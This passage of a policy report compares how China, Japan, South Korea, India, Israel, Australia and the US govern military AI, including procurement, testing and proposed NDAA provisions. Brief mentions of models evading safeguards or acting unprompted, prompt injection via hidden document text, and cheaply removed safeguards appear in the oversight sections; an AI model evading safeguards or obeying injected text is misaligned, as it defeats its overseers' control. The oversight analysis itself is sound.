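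This is some evidence that fusion works, although the researchers do not credit the policy. The distinction between state and private companies is also unclear. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, was until 2021 a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. Its new owners included iFlytek executives.

The number of awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The study reports this as a 16 per cent increase, but its figures give 20 per cent. An earlier CSET study, based on 343 contracts from 2020, estimated that PLA investment in AI was roughly equal to the American military's. The newer study's totals omit classified purchases, so they cannot confirm or refute that estimate.

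### DeepSeek in uniform

PLA requests for particular language models became common in 2025. Cheung and Lau, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of PLA notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. These were a tiny share of the several million notices posted in that time, since the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the notices Jamestown had found.

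*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) describes several requests for AI models and chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American law bars from export to China, to run DeepSeek and Qwen. In August 2025, a unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to work with "psychological attack" systems.

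*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency IANS, describes more recent cases from a US congressional investigation. In October 2024, the PLA asked for models from Zhipu, another leading developer, to run on an office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. The investigators identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They quoted a notice dated 10 July for a cyber training range that offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice of March 2025, so the two reports may describe the same project.

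The PLA can use a company's AI model without the company's involvement, so a reference to the model does not show that its maker works with the army. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, which are the files needed to run them. DeepSeek's licence for the original V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use. A few weeks later the company released R1 under a standard open-source licence without that restriction. American developers removed similar bans in the same period. The PLA could probably have ignored DeepSeek's ban at little risk. No Chinese company has had a public dispute with its defence ministry like Anthropic's with the US Department of Defense.

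The investigators reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu had a channel to the unit, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

Chinese military researchers have also used the outputs of civilian models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train Chinese systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents describing this work, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Anthropic's refusals evidently did not keep its products out of PLA research, though they did stop some American officials.

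Like American solicitations, these requests do not show what the buyer received. Probasco and colleagues withhold their source documents because the notices are sensitive and no longer online, so readers cannot check the translations. The selection of examples may also be uneven. McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for tighter chip export limits, and two Republican chairmen led the congressional investigation, so both groups had reason to choose the most alarming examples.

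### Chinese safety bodies

Several civilian bodies in China work on AI safety, and whether they reach military AI depends on the body and the kind of reach.

The Cyberspace Administration has the most power. It can require companies to register and assess public chatbots, and it can have a service suspended. Its power does not extend to military networks, because the statutes explicitly assign those to the Central Military Commission.

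The national cybersecurity standards committee, which wrote the safety framework, could influence military testing without having authority over it, as NIST did when the Pentagon adopted its security controls. The Chinese armed forces have their own series of standards, but their engineers can borrow from the civilian ones. Much of the military series is secret, so published standards cannot show how often they do this for AI.

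The nearest counterpart to a Western safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It links universities and research institutes such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has concentrated on research and exchanges with foreign institutes. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot stop the PLA from using a model. Its members' public role does not show whether they have tested a military system.

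Military-civil fusion makes informal contact between the military and civilian AI safety researchers more likely than in the United States. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences won five of the PLA contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted, and it also employs well-known researchers on AI ethics and safety, whom a military buyer could easily ask for advice. But those researchers may not have seen the institute's military projects, and a contractor's employees are poorly placed to tell the customer to stop.

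Some of the most useful published tests of the models the PLA asks for come from the United States, its main rival. Besides CAISI's work on DeepSeek, NIST found a recent Zhipu model to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the investigation. The committee added that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. These tests cover the public versions, so it remains uncertain how the PLA's copies behave, as it does for the Pentagon's copies of American models.

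CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety. The channel's value for military AI will depend on whom Beijing sends. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration could discuss chatbots and criminal misuse with authority, but only the Central Military Commission could make and keep a promise about the PLA's weapons.

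## Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and Australia

The large powers do not apply most civilian AI rules to their armed forces and govern military AI mainly through internal orders. Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and Australia follow this pattern only in part, and Japan departs from it most. None of the five has its own frontier developer, so they are also customers for other countries' models.

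### Japan

Japan promulgated its AI Promotion Act on 4 June 2025. Two days later the defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced a guideline on responsible AI in weapons research. He wanted more military AI because of new ways of fighting and a shrinking population, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025).

Japan's AI promotion Act has no clause excluding defence, and it mentions national security as a reason why AI matters (Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025)). Excluding defence would have changed little, because the Act sets no penalties and mostly instructs the state to promote AI. But the prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, which may ask any ministry, including the defence ministry, for documents and explanations. The EU's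 AI Office has no comparable access to armed forces.

Japan exempts systems that handle classified or national security information from its rules for buying generative AI. The rules require each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer, assess the risks of each system and use set checklists when buying (OECD's *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026)). The government approved a second version in June 2026, and Hamamoto (2026), who works for an AI vendor, reports in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* that it keeps the exemption. As in the United States, the exemption depends on the system, not the ministry, so the rules would probably cover an ordinary office chatbot at the defence ministry.

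For weapons research, the defence ministry wrote a stricter procedure than any Japanese civilian developer has to follow under the Act. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) sorts projects as follows:

1. Officials ask whether the AI's output affects any destructive function of the system it belongs to. If it does not, the project is low-risk, and the office running it assesses itself.
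2. If it does, a panel that includes legal experts reviews the concept before work starts. The weapon must be usable within international and domestic law, and it must not be a lethal weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The ministry cancels a project that fails.
3. A project that passes is high-risk. Specialists inside the ministry then review it at several milestones, such as before design approval and before testing, and consult outsiders when necessary. They check seven matters: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and legal compliance.

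For example, in September 2026 the ministry's procurement agency invited bids for research on swarms of small attack drones, to be used against small vessels and lightly armoured vehicles near Japan's islands. Planning papers put the cost at 2.5 billion yen, and the specification is not public (Bell (2026), in *Japan opens multi-agent UAV system technology tender*). Software that steers armed drones towards a target affects a destructive function, so the swarm should go to the legal panel. A swarm that nobody directed would fail the review, but one whose operator chose the stretch of sea and the hour might pass, because the guideline's standard is an "appropriate level of human judgment", which is close to the American wording and equally open to interpretation.

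The guideline covers only research and development, so a finished product from abroad does not go through the review, whatever its software can do. In May 2026 the Australian firm DefendTex and a Japanese partner won a 3.68 billion yen contract to supply drones to the ministry, according to Bell. That is more than the swarm research will cost. The same limit could matter for command software. Beijing Daily's *日本自卫队指挥体系或引入美国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August Kyodo report, says the ministry was studying American companies' AI to help commanders analyse a battle, select targets and even issue orders.

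The Japan Times pointed to two other weaknesses. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and the reviews depend on how much proprietary AI data companies disclose. An American frontier developer is unlikely to open its training data to a foreign ministry, so the transparency check would be hardest to apply to the most capable models.

On 27 November 2026 Japan's defence ministry replaced its 2024 basic policy with a Defence AI Vision, which also covers military use. The older policy required that "human involvement must be ensured", and the new one states as a principle that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo story, calls the new language stronger. It is stronger on accountability, but less clearly so on control, since a commander can bear responsibility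 for a weapon that picked its own target. The vision also tells staff to keep human judgment in decisions and not to accept AI recommendations blindly, which is close to the EU's civilian rule on automation bias.

The civilian and military papers take a similar position on dependence on vendors. The military vision warns against relying too heavily on one product or supplier. Hamamoto describes the civilian position as more specific, since suppliers must be able to identify the model and its version and must design the system so that the buyer can move to another.

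The need for speed is the main pressure on these rules. After studying the war between Iran and the US-Israeli side, the ministry concluded in September that Japan's forces must keep pace with American decisions, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The government plans to reflect this conclusion in its three main security documents by the end of the year. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, had promised that the new AI policy would balance rapid adoption with safety (Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026)).

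The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has an unusually formal link with the armed forces. The Ministry of Defense is one of twelve ministries that take part in the institute, and it sits on the council that reviews government policy for it (J-AISI (2026)). The ministry therefore has a say in the institute, but the arrangement gives J-AISI no right to see or test military models. The appendix to the ministry's guideline suggests 14 tools for checking a project, all from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, although J-AISI had published its own guides to evaluation and to simulated attacks in 2024.

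### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the first AI law covering all sectors to come fully into force, since the EU is phasing its own in. The Korean Act mainly regulates "high-impact" AI, in fields such as energy, drinking water and health care, and, like the EU's Act, excludes AI used only for security or national defence (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*). It leaves the details of this exclusion to a presidential decree.

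The Act's high-impact list includes software that assesses schoolchildren, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that the supplier must arrange human supervision and keep records of its safety measures. Because of the exclusion, a supplier of software that ranks artillery targets for the army has no such duties under the Act.

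The Korean digital rights group Jinbonet listed the defence exemption among the Act's most disputed features in a report for APC (2025), an international network of such groups. It also criticised the Act for banning no uses of AI and for its weak penalties. These weaknesses make the defence exemption matter less, because it lifts fewer restrictions than the EU's does. Companies need only "make efforts" to assess effects on human rights, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

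The South Korean defence ministry's Defence Innovation 4.0, a March 2023 plan for forces and technology, envisages a move from remotely controlled systems to semi-autonomous and then autonomous ones. The ministry opened a defence AI centre in April 2024 to support it. The plan has no equivalent of Japan's review, which a project can fail. South Korea has been more specific in its diplomacy. It hosted the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul and backed the resulting non-binding declaration, under which people remain responsible for military AI.

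In the 2000s a Samsung company developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for South Korea's border with North Korea that could detect intruders by itself. Accounts differed on whether it could also fire by itself, but officials said a soldier had to approve the shot. In 2018 more than 50 foreign researchers threatened to boycott the university KAIST over a military AI centre it had opened with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They dropped the threat after KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. This public commitment by a civilian university was more specific than any in the later defence plan.

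South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. Article 12 of the Act gives it a statutory basis (Ministry of Science and ICT (2025)), which the American and British institutes lack. But the defence exclusion applies to the whole Act, so the institute's legal tasks do not cover the excluded systems. The defence ministry could still ask for its help, though no such request is public.

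### India

India has no AI statute from which its armed forces would need an exemption. Under the electronics and IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, existing laws continue to apply, and companies and agencies follow seven voluntary principles. These include accountability and "People First", which covers human oversight. The closest equivalent to a military exemption is in the data protection act of 2023, which allows the government to exempt state bodies on security grounds.

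The military paper came a year earlier, in October 2024, when General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for examining a system. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

Both lists include fairness, safety and some form of transparency, but only the civilian list includes human oversight and accountability. A munition that chose its own targets could in theory do well on all five military principles if it were accurate, secure and well documented, because none of them concerns who decides to attack. Targeting orders may settle that question, but they are not public. India was one of the few states to vote against the December 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. It is also not a party to the protocol to the Geneva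 Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, although the customary law of armed conflict still binds it.

Much of the equipment came before the framework. In July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, unveiled 75 military AI products at one event, more than two years before the framework existed. In October 2025 Indian newspapers quoted Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during that May's fighting with Pakistan, as saying its AI tools were 94 per cent accurate. The figure is hard to use because it could mean that the software correctly identified 94 per cent of enemy radars or that 94 per cent of its suggestions passed a human check, and the two would have different consequences. A published evaluation under the framework would have to specify which was measured.

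DRDO, the state defence research organisation, helped to write the criteria and also develops weapons. Its involvement brought technical knowledge to the framework but makes outside checking more valuable. The obvious civilian body to do that checking is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. However, the institute has no published military role. India is also missing from J-AISI's list of the ten members of the international network of safety institutes, so it has less access to other countries' testing methods.

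### Israel

The December 2023 policy of Israel's innovation ministry tells civilian regulators to handle AI sector by sector, mostly through guidance rather than new law. Its principles include reliability, transparency and accountability. It does not govern the armed forces. The Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 explicitly exempts security bodies, including military intelligence, from liability for infringements they reasonably commit in the course of their duties.

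Most public knowledge of Israeli military AI comes from journalists. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that they said scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed intelligence officers were the main sources. They alleged that:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.
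- The army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong.
- Some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.
- In the first weeks, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on one junior militant.
- Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a suspect had gone home, where strikes then often took place.

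If the sample was representative, a 10 per cent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking the whole list at twenty seconds a name would take about 206 hours, or three working days for a team of ten. These figures show the scale of the claims, not the number of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In both accounts, staff used a computer system that brought together information on suspected militants. The accounts conflict on whether the system scored people and how much checking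 followed.

Later inquiries supported parts of the reporting. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch concluded that Lavender and three other tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increased the risk of unlawful strikes. That November a UN special committee on Israeli practices criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. In December *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack but said it had continued to obey the law. The *Times* report and the military's acknowledgement are good corroboration of the looser limit on civilian deaths. The evidence on Lavender's error rate is weaker, since none of these investigators is known to have examined the software, its logs or the original sample.

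Accounts conflict on whether Israel has a practice gap on human control. The military promised independent verification, but its critics' sources said the verification was a formality. Published review times and rejection rates would help settle the question, as they would for Maven.

Israel has no institute in the international network, and no civilian body is known to have tested a military system. Microsoft, however, did impose a limit. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with +972 and Local Call, reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. The company found evidence for parts of the report and the next month cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry, citing its terms against mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft could switch off the services itself, which Anthropic could not do with the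 Pentagon's copies of Claude.

### Australia

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government relied on existing law and dropped an earlier proposal for compulsory guardrails on high-risk AI. Its policy for the responsible use of AI in government is more demanding, requiring agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. The policy excludes the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, though they can choose to adopt parts of it.

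Australia separates civilian from military AI by institution, whereas the EU does so by purpose and the United States by class of system. The Australian government's AI policy therefore does not cover even routine personnel software at the Department of Defence. The security argument for the exclusion is weakest for such software, because an enemy would learn very little from a statement that the department uses AI to sort leave requests.

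The most detailed Australian military paper, the defence science agency's 2021 *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, is a technical report, and a project team that ignored it would break no published rule. It asks teams to consider responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and provides a checklist, a risk matrix and a fuller assurance plan for riskier projects. Australia told the UN talks in 2019 that humans exercise control through a series of steps, from design and legal review to mission orders, not only at the moment of firing. Unlike India and Israel, Australia has accepted the treaty duty to review new weapons, including those with AI.

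Australia has bought uncrewed military systems faster than it has written policy on military AI. In September 2025 the government committed A$1.7 billion to Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine made by Anduril. In December, a week after releasing its national AI plan, it announced about A$1.4 billion for the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that Boeing developed in Australia and that had just shot down a target drone in a test. Both programmes need a settled rule on which decisions a person must make when communications fail, as they easily do under water.

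Australia's AI Safety Institute received A$29.9 million in initial funding. It advises civilian departments and regulators and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. It has no published role in testing military systems and cannot stop their use.

### The gaps by country

For each commitment, the table lists the kind of gap that the public record supports. "Not public" means that no military rule is available for comparison.

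| Country | Legal scope | Safety | Testing | Human control | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Exemption gap in generative AI purchasing; none in the Act | Standard gap: voluntary for civilians, seven checks for weapons research | Standard gap: military reviews at set milestones | Standard gap: military rule more specific | Standard gap: the ministry cancels fully autonomous lethal projects; the Act bans nothing |
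| South Korea | Exemption gap | Exemption gap | Exemption gap | Exemption gap | No ban in the Act; military limits not public |
| India | No AI statute; exemption possible in data protection | Standard gap: different principles | Standard gap: military criteria more detailed | Standard gap: a principle only on the civilian side | Not public |
| Israel | Exemption gap in privacy law | Not public | Not public | Practice gap alleged; the military denies it | Exemption gap for surveillance by military intelligence |
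| Australia | Exemption gap for the whole defence portfolio | Exemption gap | Exemption gap; military method optional | Exemption gap; military wording unsettled | Not public |

Military rules are clearly more detailed than civilian ones in Japan's reviews of weapons research and India's criteria for evaluating AI. Australia's 2021 method is also more detailed than the national plan, but its use is optional. This is partly because Japan and India chose to regulate civilian AI lightly, so military rules could go further without being very strict. Defence officials also have a practical reason to write such rules. The Japanese ministry wanted its guideline to tell companies in advance what reviewers would ask, because a firm may hesitate to join a weapons project that the ministry could cancel for reasons it never explained.

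## Should military AI answer to civilian rules?

Japan's defence ministry reviews weapons research more strictly than Japanese law regulates civilian developers, so separate military rules are not necessarily weak. Hardly anyone proposes applying every civilian rule to armies. For example, a benefits agency can let claimants appeal decisions made with AI, but an army cannot let a tank crew appeal before attacking it. The disagreement is about how much of military AI needs its own rules, and who outside the armed forces should check that those rules work.

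### The case for separate rules

EU lawmakers excluded military AI from the AI Act on the grounds that war already has its own law, and American diplomats make a similar argument at the UN. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill, which no product safety rule could accommodate. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, which helps develop that law, asked states in 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons because it thought the existing ones left too much open. Defenders of separate rules can reply that any new rules on weapons should also be part of the law of war, and governments took that approach in Geneva in November. This reply works for weapons, but not for software that sorts recruits or combines citizens' phone records, which closely resembles civilian software and which the law of armed conflict hardly covers.

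Armed forces also have an older and tougher tradition of testing. The White House budget office partly relied on this when it said national security systems had their own governance, and Michael Horowitz trusts the forces to insist on weapons that work. A trial in which soldiers play the enemy is harder than anything civilian agencies must do. But the tradition developed around weapons, and a model that summarises intelligence may never have a formal operational test. Hegseth also halved the staff of the operational test office in 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut its budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. One could fairly reply that a weakened test office needs money, not a civilian rulebook, and that civilian agencies have no pass mark either. But a tradition that depends on each year's budget is a poor reason for a permanent exemption.

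Secrecy is the most practical argument against holding military AI to civilian rules. An enemy who learns that a targeting model fails in fog will attack in fog, and the Pentagon declines to discuss reviews of particular weapons. To address this, Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would have the test office publish general standards for testing AI in weapons, while the defence committees would receive classified briefings on failures twice a year. Officials could object that briefing more people raises the risk of leaks, but this objection is weak, since Congress has overseen secret programmes for decades. They could also object that a senator who learns of a fault in a closed briefing cannot tell voters about it, which is a real drawback of any classified oversight.

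Finally, delay can lead to deaths and the loss of military advantage. Hegseth holds this view most strongly, and the Senate Appropriations Committee listed the "lagging pace" of buying new technology among the weaknesses that operations in 2026 had exposed. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed agree that delay is dangerous but deny that oversight causes it. The summary of their bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), warns that slowness risks "ceding decisive military advantage" and calls human oversight "not a brake on adoption". The senators cite no programme that oversight made faster, so their claim is as untested as Hegseth's. The best-documented delays come from the security approvals that Courtney described, which the Pentagon could shorten without dropping any safety tests.

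### The case for shared rules

Civilian agencies and armed forces now buy the same models, so rules for one side affect the other. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal that would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress regulates the whole industry. The military version of a model differs from the public one in its tuning, data and tools, so civilian rules may not suit all of it. A government could regulate the shared part once and leave the alterations to the defence ministry. The EU already comes close to this, because developers owe duties on a general-purpose model even if one of its buyers is an army.

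Civilian and military AI can also share the same failures. If a hidden sentence in a document can hijack a model at a bank, it can probably hijack a copy of that model at a military headquarters. In the proposal Vincent describes, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days. The companies would also disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

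These reports would go to the Pentagon, but nothing in the proposal as Vincent describes it would make the Pentagon warn a hospital that uses the same model. Defence officials would object that a warning would also reveal to the enemy how to attack. American agencies face this dilemma with software flaws, and they use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. The process is an imperfect precedent for AI because the NSA, a leading participant, has its own reasons to keep flaws. A developer may also need to retrain a model to remove unwanted behaviour, so users could stay exposed for longer than with an ordinary bug.

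The third argument is that excluding military AI from civilian rules without a substitute leaves nobody outside the military to check it. The privacy group EPIC made a similar complaint about NSPM-11, and in October *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urged Congress to write safeguards into the 2027 defence act. The Pentagon's defenders can point out that Congress, the courts and government auditors are all outside it. But auditors arrive long after a system is in use, and courts seldom hear from foreigners injured by a strike. Officials often cite the person who approves each strike as the main safeguard, but Just Security warns that these people may defer to AI despite contrary evidence and lose the skill to judge for themselves.

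Secrecy is the only one of the four reasons for separate rules that affects who does the checking, and security clearances for outside inspectors solve most of that problem. Someone can therefore accept that armies need different rules and still want an outsider to enforce them or at least inspect the results.

### The Senate's draft for 2027

US legislators have come closest to acting on this. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for 2027 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The draft's main AI provision, section 1647, largely follows the Coons–Reed bill, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, and borrows much from Kelly's bill.

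The text of section 1647, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make the Pentagon's existing phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", a matter of statute. It would work as follows:

1. The department puts each autonomous weapon in Level 1 or Level 2, depending on the risk to human life or safety if it fails.
2. Designers let operators supervise the weapon, stop an attack and take manual control when an enemy jams it. They also keep records of how it chose targets. All this applies "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three duties only where the design makes them appropriate.
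3. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defence secretary names, verifies the system before development and again before fielding. A verification lasts three years.
4. The operational test office ensures that the system works against an adaptive enemy, with the full list of tests for Level 2.
5. The department records failures and near misses, including cases where software picked a wrong target and nobody fired.

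The largest gain from writing these requirements into statute is that the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive them, since it can waive only requirements that no statute imposes. The risk levels add less than they seem to, because the drafters did not specify how much more human judgment a Level 2 weapon needs. Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage, while section 1647 would require only one, who would first consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Unless Hegseth named someone else, that official would be the under secretary who already runs the Barrier Removal Board.

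Some of the wording in the Senate's definition could defeat its own purpose. A drone that searches a valley for an hour and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous under the directive and needs senior review. Under the Senate's definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find a class of target that an operator chose. Terminal guidance normally means the last part of a flight, so the drone's hour-long search probably would not qualify for this exception, but a missile that dives on whichever tank it finds at the end of its flight might escape review. The *HALO Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), a rival Democratic bill, is closer to the directive because one of its definitions explicitly leaves out general classes of target and particular models of tank.

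The draft treats Maven inconsistently too. Section 1647 applies to AI that helps to validate or acquire targets for lethal attacks, which would bring targeting software under rules like those for weapons. But it also exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven is not a weapon system. The better reading is that Maven is covered, because otherwise the provision on targeting AI would have almost no effect. A Pentagon lawyer could still argue the opposite. On that reading, Maven would be exempt from the design rules, the senior review and the operational tests, and only the duty to record incidents would clearly remain.

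The ban on domestic surveillance is even weaker. It covers tracking or profiling people in the United States, whatever the source of the data, but exempts activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". An agency that may lawfully buy phone-location records could therefore keep analysing them with AI. The section also applies only to lethal weapons and targeting software, so it might not cover a language model that mapped Americans' movements. The published wording of OpenAI's contract restricts the use of purchased data more than this statute would.

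The nuclear ban is clearer. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allowed it. The *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) justifies such bans on the ground that some decisions are too consequential for machines, whatever the machines' merits. But software could still choose the targets or recommend a launch. In a separate bill, Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out.

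These rules would have the least force in wartime. The committee called the section temporary until the technology matures, and wrote that nothing in it should prevent "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. That clause does not suspend the rules outright, but a commander in a campaign like the one against Iran could cite it whenever a review took too long.

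Congress would also learn less than the list of duties implies. The department would have to report every January until 2037 on the "administration" of the section, but the drafters did not require the report to include test results or incidents. They told the department to model its incident records on aviation safety reporting. In the American civilian system, pilots report to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Senate's repository, by contrast, would belong to the department that employs the people reporting and buys the systems they report on.

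### The House version and the vote count

The House bill leaves most of this to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its own directive and to consider many of the issues that the Senate committee settled in detail, according to Arms Control Today. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the same difference across both bills, with the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. The House approach has one advantage, which is that a directive is quicker to correct than a statute with contradictory definitions. But the public has not yet seen the rewrite that Trump ordered.

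Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill in July to require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for every intentionally lethal use of AI weapons, with an exception for missile defence. Because the three terms are alternatives, a commander could satisfy the rule with the loosest one. The bill's other, stricter requirement is that for five years commanders confirm every AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI. That would catch targets that a model made up, but it might not have prevented the strike on the Iranian school if an old database that contained the error counted as the second source.

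The full House has passed its version of the defense bill, but by mid-October the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In July, a motion to open debate on the Senate version got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). Neither that vote nor the one in committee was specifically about AI. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on joint weapons technology (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). No final text appears to be public. If both chambers have not passed one by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, the next Congress must start again.

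### Independent testing and classified reports

Kelly's bill has two features that the committee left out of section 1647. The first would stop a bad weapon before use, because the Pentagon could not field any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision until the director of operational test and evaluation certified it. Testers would first subject the weapon to jamming, spoofing and other deception, and would repeat the tests after any significant software update. The second feature is a requirement for twice-yearly reports listing the autonomous weapons in development or in service, and for two classified briefings a year on failures, which would let legislators compare the department's promises with its operations.

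The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a smaller step towards joint testing. Under its draft text, the Pentagon would keep a central list of test facilities, including those of universities, companies and other federal agencies, and could set up regional test centres. This would make it easier for military and civilian testers to share equipment, but it would not give CAISI the right to see a military model. CAISI would still need the Pentagon's consent to repeat its tests on an altered version.

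| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | Main cost | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate section 1647 | Standard gap on human control and testing | New reviews every three years; more work for a test office facing cuts | The House prefers to leave details to the Pentagon |
| House defence bill | Possibly the same standard gap, depending on what the Pentagon writes | Little beyond staff time | Supporters of binding rules, such as Coons and Reed |
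| Non-AI confirmation of targets | Standard gap on human control | Slower strikes, and some missed targets | Conflicts with Hegseth's priority on speed; not in section 1647 |
| Test office certificate | Standard gap on testing | Possible delays to weapons; more testers | The Senate committee left it out |
| Classified briefings on failures | Practice gap | Some risk of leaks; voters learn little | The Senate committee chose a general yearly report |
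| Reports from large AI contractors | Standard gap with the EU's incident reporting | Paperwork and a new certification every 90 days | No declared opponent; contractors would bear the cost |
| CAISI tests of altered models | Part of the exemption gap left by excluding national security systems | Clearances, secure computers and military specialists | Needs the consent of the Pentagon and perhaps the vendor |

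The certificate and the briefings would do the most for their cost. The test office already has staff with the right clearances, though fewer than in 2024, and its certificate would be harder to set aside than a review by the official responsible for fast adoption. Senator Chris Coons says the department can innovate rapidly without "running roughshod over safety concerns" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). The department is more likely to manage this if Congress pays for the testers as well as ordering the tests.

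### A civilian board for nuclear weapons plants

Congress has faced a similar problem with the factories and laboratories that make nuclear weapons. Until the late 1980s the Energy Department both ran these sites and judged their safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent civilian agency whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its staff hold security clearances, and some work permanently at the sites. The board can investigate accidents and demand documents, but classified details stay secret. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but the energy secretary must state publicly whether he accepts its formal recommendations.

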